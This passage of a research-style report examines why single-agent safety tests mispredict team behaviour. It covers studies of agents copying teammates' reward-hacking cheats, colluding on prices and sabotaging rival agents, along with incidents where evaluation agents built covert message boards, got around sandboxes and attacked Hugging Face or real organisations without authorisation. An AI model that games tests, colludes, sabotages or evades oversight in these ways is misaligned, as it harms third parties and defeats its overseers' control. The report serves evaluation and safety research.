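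With only 30 invented requests, none of the 12 contrasts remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, although Gemini's total did. The researchers then added 84 requests adapted from published benchmarks. Across all 114, rewording raised compliance by 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, and these increases remained significant after the correction. Claude's compliance did not change. But on the added requests alone, Gemini's total shrank from 30 points to 10, and DeepSeek's went from +21 to −6, which could be due to chance. The evidence that rewording matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the pipeline as a whole makes models less safe. No human audit confirmed that every reworded request was still harmful, so the effect of rewording is also open to question.

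### What the judge adds

GPT-4o-mini judged whether the executors had complied. Liu and colleagues had two other models judge 898 of the outputs again, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The GPT and Claude judges agreed on 68% of the outputs, but they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so κ is 0.18/0.50 = 0.36. The other two pairs of judges reached 0.51 and 0.56, which is only moderate agreement.

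A judge's errors cancel out in a comparison between conditions only if they are the same size in each, and here they sometimes were not. In a subset with one run per request, rewording raised GPT-4o-mini's measured compliance by 27 points under the GPT judge and 23 under the Gemini judge, but lowered it by 3 points under the Claude judge. A human annotator disagreed with the GPT judge on five of 20 sampled outputs, and in all five the judge had counted operational advice as compliance. A planner's steps give the executor more operational detail to repeat, so a judge that counts such advice as compliance might overestimate a team's compliance more than a single agent's.

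Shen and colleagues, who found that AI consultancies wrote less ethical proposals than single agents, took several precautions against such errors. They tested whether a proposal's length affected its score, and they told human raters to consider what a proposal would do if carried out, however carefully it was phrased. Using the human ratings instead of the AI graders' scores reduced the gap by only about a fifth, as did leaving out refusals.

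The instructions are harder to rule out as a cause. The single agent simulated a discussion among the consultancy's roles, while each member of the consultancy had its own role, often a narrow one such as cost analysis. Testing a single agent that took on each role in turn, with the same instructions, would show how much of the gap comes from the roles and how much from the exchange of messages. In the software tasks, Shen and colleagues reduced another difference by allowing the single agent more iterations, since it had to do all the work itself.

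### When splitting a task removes the answers

Even the same test of the same model can give different scores. In late 2024, government-backed institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore ran one mathematics benchmark on one model and got different results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that they traced the difference to token limits and to how their software read the model's answers.

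This prompted a much larger study of test conditions, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). Gringras publicly registered the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, produced 62,808 answers, and 60,112 remained after exclusions. The questions came from four benchmarks. Three used multiple-choice questions about social bias, truthfulness, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's opinions). The fourth tested whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

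Each model answered questions in four arrangements. On average, 75.9% of answers were safe when the model answered directly, 75.1% when it worked in a loop with simple tools, and 75.0% when a critic running on the same model reviewed its answer. The safe share fell to 68.6% in a map-reduce arrangement, where the model split the question into parts, separate workers answered them, and a final agent combined the results.

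The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, and the architecture explained 0.5%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.3% and 0.4%.) This comparison makes architecture look less important than it can be. The benchmark was bound to explain a large share because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. When models answered directly, 90.8% of their answers on bias were safe, but only 33.8% of their answers on sycophancy were. The figure for architecture reflects only its average effect, in which opposite effects cancel out. DeepSeek V3.2's truthfulness score, for example, varied by 47.5 points between architectures.

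Gringras traced much of the loss under map-reduce to missing answer options. In a sample of 150 runs, half of the questions included options, but only 8 of the 423 worker inputs contained them. The final agent still received the whole question, but it had to combine the work of agents that had not received the options.

To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to the workers for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. Across five models, direct answers were safe in 854 of 1,000 cases, ordinary map-reduce answers in 681, and map-reduce answers with the options restored in 784. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, ranging from 91% for Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4. The new instructions also told workers to consider the options, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of restoring them.

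A company that uses this map-reduce team for multiple-choice questions would get the worse results in practice. But if its users ask ordinary questions, there are no answer options to lose, so the measured drop would be a poor forecast of the team's performance.

### The same questions without options

Gringras also gave five models the same items in both formats, with these results:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
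|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Avoiding bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

The question format can also change how models rank. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best on multiple-choice questions, at 57.1%, but Opus 4.6 did best on open-ended ones, at 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2. If evaluators test single models with multiple-choice questions and teams with open-ended ones, they may attribute to teamwork a difference that a single model would also have shown between the two formats.

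These differences combine the effects of format and scoring, because software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while a language model judged the open-ended ones. They are also less certain than their decimal places make them look. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an early account of the study, reported a difference of 16.2 points for bias, more than three times the figure in the revised paper.

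Mistakes in the test software can have effects just as large. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, the scoring program sometimes mistook the word "I" at the start of a sentence for an answer letter. Two frameworks differed by 48 points until Gringras corrected the program, which cut the difference to 15. The plan had also allowed 2,048 tokens for the more complex arrangements, but a configuration error limited them all to 1,024. Of the 625 empty responses that Gringras excluded, 519 had hit the limit. How evaluators count unreadable answers can even reverse a result. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the loop with tools lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points if such answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 if they were left out.

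### When is a difference small enough to ignore?

Suppose the travel company runs 20 trips with a single agent and 20 with a team, and the single agent and the team each make two mistakes. The observed difference in error rates is zero, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −16 to +16 percentage points. A test that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one.

An equivalence test checks whether the evidence rules out every difference large enough to matter. Evaluators choose a margin, such as 2 points in either direction, before they see the data, so that they can't widen it until the test succeeds. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a loss of 2 points or more and one to reject a gain that large. If both succeed at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, and the evaluators can call the two results equivalent. With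 a 10% error rate, the travel company would need about 1,200 trips in each condition to meet a 2-point margin, even if the observed difference were zero.

In Gringras's study, adding a critic lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.37 to −0.28. The interval excludes zero, so the loss is statistically significant. The whole interval also lies within the 2-point margin Gringras had registered, so by that standard the loss is too small to matter.

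This conclusion holds only for the average. The critic lowered the score on bias by 7.6 points and raised the score on truthfulness by 4.1. Most of the loss on bias came from questions whose answer was in the accompanying text, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A further experiment suggests that the critic's instructions caused this loss. Extra rounds of review with neutral instructions changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points for every model. With the same number of rounds, strict instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy by 2 to 22 points, partly because the models more often said the text did not contain the answer. This mistake lowers accuracy, but it is a different problem from choosing a prejudiced answer.

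Averaging over models can hide even more. Under map-reduce, the average score for resisting sycophancy across five models rose by 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average would therefore mislead a company that deploys Opus. The content of the workers' questions may partly explain the difference between the two models. Sycophantic answers were more common when these questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, and Opus included such details about twice as often as Llama.

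### Why other experiments find large gaps

Srinivasan and colleagues found a 59-point gap with Mythos Preview on the sepsis task. They scored the programs by running them, so answer formats and judges cannot explain the gap. On the news recommender, which they scored the same way, the gap for the same model was only 3 points.

They also included a single agent whose instructions had two extra sentences making it responsible for its system's safety. Several of their remedies for teams also mentioned safety, so they used this agent to help check whether a remedy did more than remind the agents to be careful.

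Further evidence links the sepsis gap to how the teams worked. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than the basic teams. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them, the difference shrank to 4 points. A language model identified these behaviours in the transcripts. It was given information about how well each program had performed, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

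These results are compatible with the small average effects in Gringras's study because the tasks differ so much. Gringras's agents answered short questions, most of which had an answer key. They exchanged a few messages in a fixed order, and the map-reduce workers did not communicate with one another. The programmers in the sepsis task worked on shared files over many steps and had to trade safety against cost. One agent could therefore make a decision that affected every patient, or leave a problem for someone else. Hagag and colleagues' harmful tasks also took several steps and required tools, and the architecture determined which agents knew the purpose of the work.

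Gringras's results are the better guide for a team that answers questions and has a critic check the answers, while the software experiments are more relevant to a team that builds something together. Either way, the company needs results for its own model, because the effect varied greatly between models in both kinds of study.

### Rules for a fair comparison

To compare a component forecast with a system's result, evaluators should:

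1. Write down the forecast, the formula behind it and the largest error they would accept before they run the team.
2. Give the single agent and the team the same original requests, information and tools, and record what each agent in the team actually receives.
3. Use the same answer format and scoring rule for both, and choose the format that users will encounter.
4. Run both with the token limits they will have in use. To find out whether teamwork itself helps, add a comparison with equal total computing effort, which Kim and colleagues matched only loosely.
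5. Report refusals, unreadable answers and answers cut off by a limit separately, and note which agent refused and at what stage.
6. Score outcomes directly where possible, for example by running the program. Otherwise, use several judges that don't know which system produced an output, and check a sample by hand.
7. Report the error for each model and task with a confidence interval, and use an equivalence test before calling two results the same.
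8. If they want to explain the gap, change one thing at a time and repeat the changes in a different order.

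## Which behaviours appear only when agents influence one another?

A team of agents can behave differently from a single agent given the same tasks, tools and scoring, because agents in a team affect one another. Tests of an isolated agent miss several such effects. An agent may copy what a teammate did. Many copies of one model may make the same choice at once and overload a shared resource. Agents may also adapt to their rivals, as shops do when a competitor changes its prices.

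### Copying a teammate's cheat

Imitation occurs when an agent becomes more likely to do something after seeing another agent do it. A solo test measures how often an agent starts the behaviour on its own, but not how it responds to seeing the behaviour in others.

Vaid (2026) measured both in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

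The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected, even though the instructions explicitly forbade this.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. A forecast based on the solo rate would have been 87 percentage points too low for the agents that saw an accepted cheat.

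Some problems may be easier to cheat on than others, which could explain part of that difference. Vaid therefore also planted records that were identical except for the number of accepted cheats. The table shows how many agents cheated.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

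Imitation did not cause the 44% in the first row. The team instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid added this sentence to lone agents' instructions, 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 team agents with an empty record and without the sentence, only 4 cheated. Part of the gap between the solo agents and the teams therefore came from their different instructions.

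Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or set-ups, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Agents may copy a cheat because the "accepted" label works as permission, or because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding one line to the record to report that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated, so catching a cheat is not enough to prevent copying if the team can still read it.

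Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating, but mostly before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

The influence could also persist after the teammate was gone. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% compared with 32%). The tendency to cheat was mostly in the conversation history, so evaluators who restart an agent before every test would miss it.

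### When does copying spread?

A behaviour can spread through a large group even if each agent is unlikely to copy it. What matters is the spread number, the average number of agents that pick up the behaviour directly from one agent:

spread number = contacts × chance of conversion.

If the spread number is below 1, each round of copying is smaller than the last and the behaviour dies out. If it is above 1, the behaviour spreads until few agents are left to adopt it.

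In an invented example, a travel company has several thousand booking agents that can read parts of a shared log. One agent discovers that it can skip the approval step by marking a trip as urgent. Each agent that reads about this has a 10% chance of copying it.

| | 5 agents read each entry | 15 agents read each entry |
|---|---|---|
| Spread number | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| New copies in round 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
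| New copies in round 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| New copies in round 3 | 0.13 | 3.4 |
| Average total after 10 rounds, with the original | 2 | 171 |

The agents in both columns run on the same model and would get the same score in a solo test. The company has changed only how many agents can read each entry. When the spread number is 0.5, evaluators can correct the solo forecast by dividing it by 1 − 0.5. If agents start using the shortcut by themselves on 1% of trips, copying raises the total to about 1% / (1 − 0.5) = 2%. This correction fails if the spread number is above 1, because the sum of all the rounds keeps growing.

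Among real agents, the chance of conversion can rise as a behaviour spreads. In Vaid's experiments, agents were more likely to cheat after seeing three cheats than after seeing one. Agents' contacts may also overlap, in which case several copies of the behaviour reach the same few agents.

Vaid tested spreading directly in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds in networks where the honest agents gave no warnings. Warnings kept the share at 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The spread number depends on the task as well as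 on the model and the network.

Some agents cheated on the first problem without copying another agent. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at most 6 of the 191 live agents in each network (about 3%) could have seen its code in the first round, but 11% cheated in that round. A further experiment suggests that seeing honest work fail can push agents towards cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record in teams of the same size.

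Outside an experiment, influence is even harder to separate from agents' existing tendencies. For example, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, some found a shared message board, but Anderson points out that these agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### Preferences that appear after the first move

Groups can also develop a preference that their members do not show when tested alone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) demonstrated this with a game. In each round, two agents from a group of 24 each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but no information that it belonged to a group.

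The groups of agents each came to agree on one letter. When the choice was between Q and M, none of the four models tested had a measurable preference on its first move, but the groups settled on one letter more often than the other.

The choices of Llama 3.1 70B show how this happened. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is indistinguishable from an even split, and 56.3% of the time on their third. After failing to match with M and then with Q, agents next chose M 84.8% of the time. After failing with Q and then with M, they next chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Without a bias, these two figures would be equal. As agents with more experience favoured M, their partners matched on M more often, which strengthened the preference.

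So the agents were unbiased only while their memory was empty. The model was already biased in how it responded to certain histories, but the first-move test included no histories.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether such conventions are spontaneous. They described the game to 14 models, most of which identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The conventions may therefore reproduce published results from the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the simulation makes agreement likely by having agents keep the name that matched most recently.

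*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original researchers, answers that the models assumed they had a single partner. If agents had just repeated their first successful letter, different pairs would have got stuck on different letters. The reply also points out that knowing the game does not explain why one of two equivalent letters wins more often. This second argument is stronger, and it concerns the result that matters most for forecasting. Even if the agents had learned from their training data that groups converge, the first-move test would not have predicted which letter they would choose.

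Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the game to 11 pairs of words and four models. Some of them also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. In their experiments, interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one. Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" on its first move, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For a given model and pair of words, the same word always won in large enough groups that reached agreement. The size needed ranged from two agents to about 10,000 across these combinations, so even testing a small team can lead to the wrong forecast for a large one.

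A different group of researchers found a related effect with opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They repeatedly picked one agent, told it what all the others thought and asked which opinion it supported. For almost all the models and opinions, the probability of supporting the first one followed the formula

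P(*m*) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]).

Here *m* is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and *h* measures the agent's own leaning toward one opinion. In a large group, *m* stops changing when *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

Suppose that β is 2. An agent that faces an evenly divided group chooses its favoured opinion 69% of the time if *h* is 0.2 and 77% of the time if *h* is 0.3. This small difference can decide what happens to a group that starts almost unanimous for the other opinion. If *h* is 0.3, the group switches to the opinion its members favour, but if *h* is 0.2, about 94% of the agents continue to support the opinion they individually disfavour. The boundary between the two outcomes is at an *h* of about 0.27.

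De Marzo and colleagues checked this calculation by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. It correctly predicted for which opinion pairs the groups would stay there and for which they would return. With one model, Gemma 3 27B, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs. The researchers call a stuck group "misaligned", meaning that it opposes its members' usual leaning, not that it does harm. The agents had no memory and could choose between only two opinions, which makes them much easier to predict than agents that work together on a project.

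### Many copies, one choice

Agents can also act alike without seeing one another. If they run on the same model and have similar instructions and information, they will often make the same choice. A choice that is harmless when one agent makes it may cause harm when fifty agents make it and all need the same resource.

Anthropic observed agents making the same choices in several experiments. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them created separate versions of the code with the same name. In several runs of a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several of them called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it, the agents all betrayed one another at the same moment.

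A solo test shows what an agent chooses and whether that choice is reasonable for one agent, but usually not how many other agents would make the same choice at the same time. Suppose a test finds that an agent makes a serious booking mistake on 1% of days. For a company with 100 such agents, this could mean about one mistake every day, or 99 days without any and then 100 mistakes at once. The average is the same, but the company might be able to fix one mistake a day and be overwhelmed by 100. As with votes, how the mistakes are spread depends on the correlation between the agents' errors.

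Anthropic gives the example of agents submitting computing jobs to a queue with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

At that rate, a single program sends 108,000 requests an hour, so most of the 2.4 million must have been repeats. The ratio of requests to accepted jobs is therefore a poor measure of how much work the agents lost. Anthropic also doesn't report how many jobs the system would have accepted if the agents had taken turns. The run does show how resending a request, a reasonable response to a busy queue, can make the queue busier when every agent does it.

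Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. But a company that starts many copies of one agent with the same instructions recreates the conditions of these experiments.

### Rivals that adapt

In a strategic interaction, an agent acts, its rivals respond, and the agent then responds to them. A solo test usually leaves out the rivals or gives them fixed behaviour.

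Pricing is a simple example. Suppose three sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10, and customers buy from the cheapest. If all three charge 20, any one of them can win every customer by charging 19. Competition should therefore push the price down towards 10. But if every price cut leads the others to cut as well, a seller may earn more by keeping its price at 20.

Anthropic tested between three and eight agents in such a market, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

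The agreement on minimum prices is clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with the same costs should also arrive at the same price. Evaluators would need to know how far the price stayed above cost to distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not report this. In a solo test, the same agents would appear only to be pursuing profit as instructed.

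Anthropic's experiment with conflicting goals produced more serious misconduct. Three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite a piece of server software in a different programming language. They shared the server and did not know about one another at first. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as someone else's. A solo test of the same assignment would have measured only how well an agent rewrites software, because no other agent would have undone its work.

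With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end within the four hours. In many of the successful runs, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

The 98% describes only how the conflicts ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. An evaluator concerned about damage to the server would have to count the attacks as well as the truces. A truce could also leave users without what they had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

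Since every run used the same kind of conflict, the results don't show how often agents behave this way in practice. But Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the experiment.

### Claude among other models

The agents in these conflicts all ran on one model. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when different models live together. It placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, where they could talk, vote, trade and explore. The agents had to obtain energy to survive. They could also punch one another, steal and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

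Each of four towns used a different model for all its agents, and a fifth town mixed the four models. The table shows the percentage of agents' actions that were violations.

| Model | Town with only this model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the project, emphasises that peaceful Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft when placed among other models. But the mixed town had only two Claude agents, which together committed only three violations in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three.

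Grok's behaviour changed much more, and for the better. If every agent in the mixed town had broken the rules as often as its model did in its own town, there would have been about 385 violations, but the paper reports 237. On this measure, mixing the models made them safer than a forecast from the separate towns would have suggested. The comparison is rough because every agent in the Grok-only town was dead within four days, so that town's rate covers a short, violent period.

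Claude's record also depends on what evaluators count. The Claude town had no violence or theft, but it had the most confirmed deception of any town, with 18 cases. In most of them, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when it still had some. In the mixed town, the researchers confirmed 12 deceptions, none by Claude agents, but the Claude agents there committed slightly more crimes than those in the Claude town.

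All these comparisons call for caution. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but published one representative run per town. They report that the general outcomes were consistent across runs but the numbers varied, and they make no causal claims about the models. The company's account also lists 352 crimes for the mixed town, compared with 237 in the paper.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Verdict, a business technology publication, the company builds agents and the systems that coordinate them. Its chief executive used the study to argue that safeguards within models are not enough and that autonomous AI needs a separate safety layer based on mathematical verification.

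The study also didn't test any agent alone. Claude's clean record came from a town with nine other Claude agents, so the experiment compares an agent's behaviour in two kinds of group and doesn't show how the agent would behave alone.

### What could a better single-agent test have revealed?

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai et al., 2025) defines an emergent systemic risk partly as one that evaluators cannot observe by testing a single model. Several behaviours in this section would not meet this definition, because a test of one agent could have revealed them if it had included the right history.

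In Vaid's test with planted records, for example, only the agent under test was live. Its teammates were entries in a file, so an evaluator can run such a test without building a team. Attributing the cheat to a teammate was also largely unnecessary. When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when the record presented it as a teammate's.

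Agents copied planted cheats in 48 of 84 cases when other agents had written them, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. An evaluator who writes an example by hand could therefore seriously underestimate how much agents will imitate one another.

The naming game allows a more complete test. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 histories. Flint and colleagues recorded a model's choice probabilities for each one, then simulated whole groups from these records. The simulations closely matched groups of live agents. De Marzo and colleagues measured how one agent responds to majorities of different sizes and used the results to forecast which groups would get stuck. Both teams measured the agent's response function rather than its response to a single situation.

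To predict identical choices, evaluators can run one agent many times from the same starting point and count how often it does the same thing. Thirty runs would probably have revealed the popular name for the game's code, but they might not have revealed the flood of job requests, because an agent with the queue to itself has little reason to keep asking. To predict those requests, evaluators would have to test the agent with a queue that is already full, then multiply its request rate by the planned number of agents.

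Strategic behaviour is harder to test with scripts. A scripted rival that matches every price cut could show whether an agent stops competing, and a script that keeps undoing an agent's work could show whether it retaliates. But a script cannot be persuaded, and a truce between three agents depends on how each responds to the others' proposals. The number of possible histories also grows too quickly to test them all when agents write freely to one another for four hours or run together for 15 days. Evaluators can sample some of these histories, but they have to let the agents interact to find out which ones actually occur.

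## What have real failures shown about component tests?

Researchers designed the experiments in the previous sections to look for differences between single agents and teams. Real failures are harder to interpret because they have no comparison group, but they show which tests an organisation relied on and what those tests left out.

### A test of single agents that turned into a team

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a component-level test. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

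To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reports OpenAI's statement that the models also ran with "reduced cyber refusals". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before acting, on these evaluations.

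Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the tasks. They could already work out the flags, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

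The incident disproved the assumption that the agents would stay separate. It did not prove ExploitGym scores wrong as forecasts of how well a model can exploit software. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, OpenAI had planned for an empty topology, with no links between agents, but the agents created links. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox, the isolated environment in which each agent worked, but the agents got around it through a service that many sandboxes shared.

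OpenAI only later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this tendency could be more than 100 times weaker when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers get. A good result for the customer version would therefore have been poor evidence that the research version was safe.

Other developers probably have similar gaps in their testing. Anderson found only two sources of multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. These were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete in business, and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

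### Did the group make the agents worse?

One reading of the incident is that agents already inclined to cheat found one another. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents came across the board while looking for other ways to pass. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. During training, the main model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating and for contacting other agents through improvised channels.

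The other reading is that interaction made the agents' conduct worse. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. Participation had been about 20% until one agent showed the others a way in. Another agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but proceeded after a second agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was only cheating on its own task.

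Agents could also restrain each other. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as manipulation. A few agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. But in about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

Both readings can be true, since the agents' inclinations largely explain which of them reached the board, and the messages they found there help explain what they did next. METR had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as directly assigned by another agent, and 21 as wanting to help the group.

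The size of the messages' effect is unknown because METR's transcripts come only from agents that used the board. There is no comparison with agents that had the same impossible tasks and budgets but never found it. Vaid's experiments on imitation, which did have comparison groups, make a large effect plausible. METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading, and warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

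### Would a system-level test have caught it?

Testing the agents together would probably have revealed this behavior, because OpenAI had already run something close to such a test by accident. Agents set up a message board during training in May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. In late June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that hosted the board, which erased the messages. It restarted the evaluations on July 7, and the agents had a new board by the next day.

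OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But a new board appeared within a day of the restart, which suggests that at least the unauthorised communication was to be expected under those conditions.

A small rehearsal might still have missed this behaviour, since only about 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents took part. To see it, evaluators would have needed many agents, large budgets and some unsolvable tasks. Testing one agent with a large budget and an unsolvable task would probably have shown it looking for ways to cheat, but not the division of labour that followed.

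Watching the agents as they worked might have been enough to stop the attack. OpenAI estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Mythos 5 and the connected runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge in a total of 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

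AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had also given no specific instruction against targeting people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed one. Both decisions relied on predicting how newer models would behave from how older ones had behaved.

Unlike most incident reports, this one gives the total number of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one of the ten runs with unauthorised actions, so Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. But those runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used accounts it had left. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so the 43 runs provide less information than 43 independent runs would. AISI can't yet say how likely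 such behaviour is elsewhere.

Faulty instructions had also led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its rules, although others with correct instructions broke the rules too. The worst conduct came mainly from one agent's persistence, so a closely watched test of a single agent might have revealed it.

### An attack divided into harmless-looking tasks

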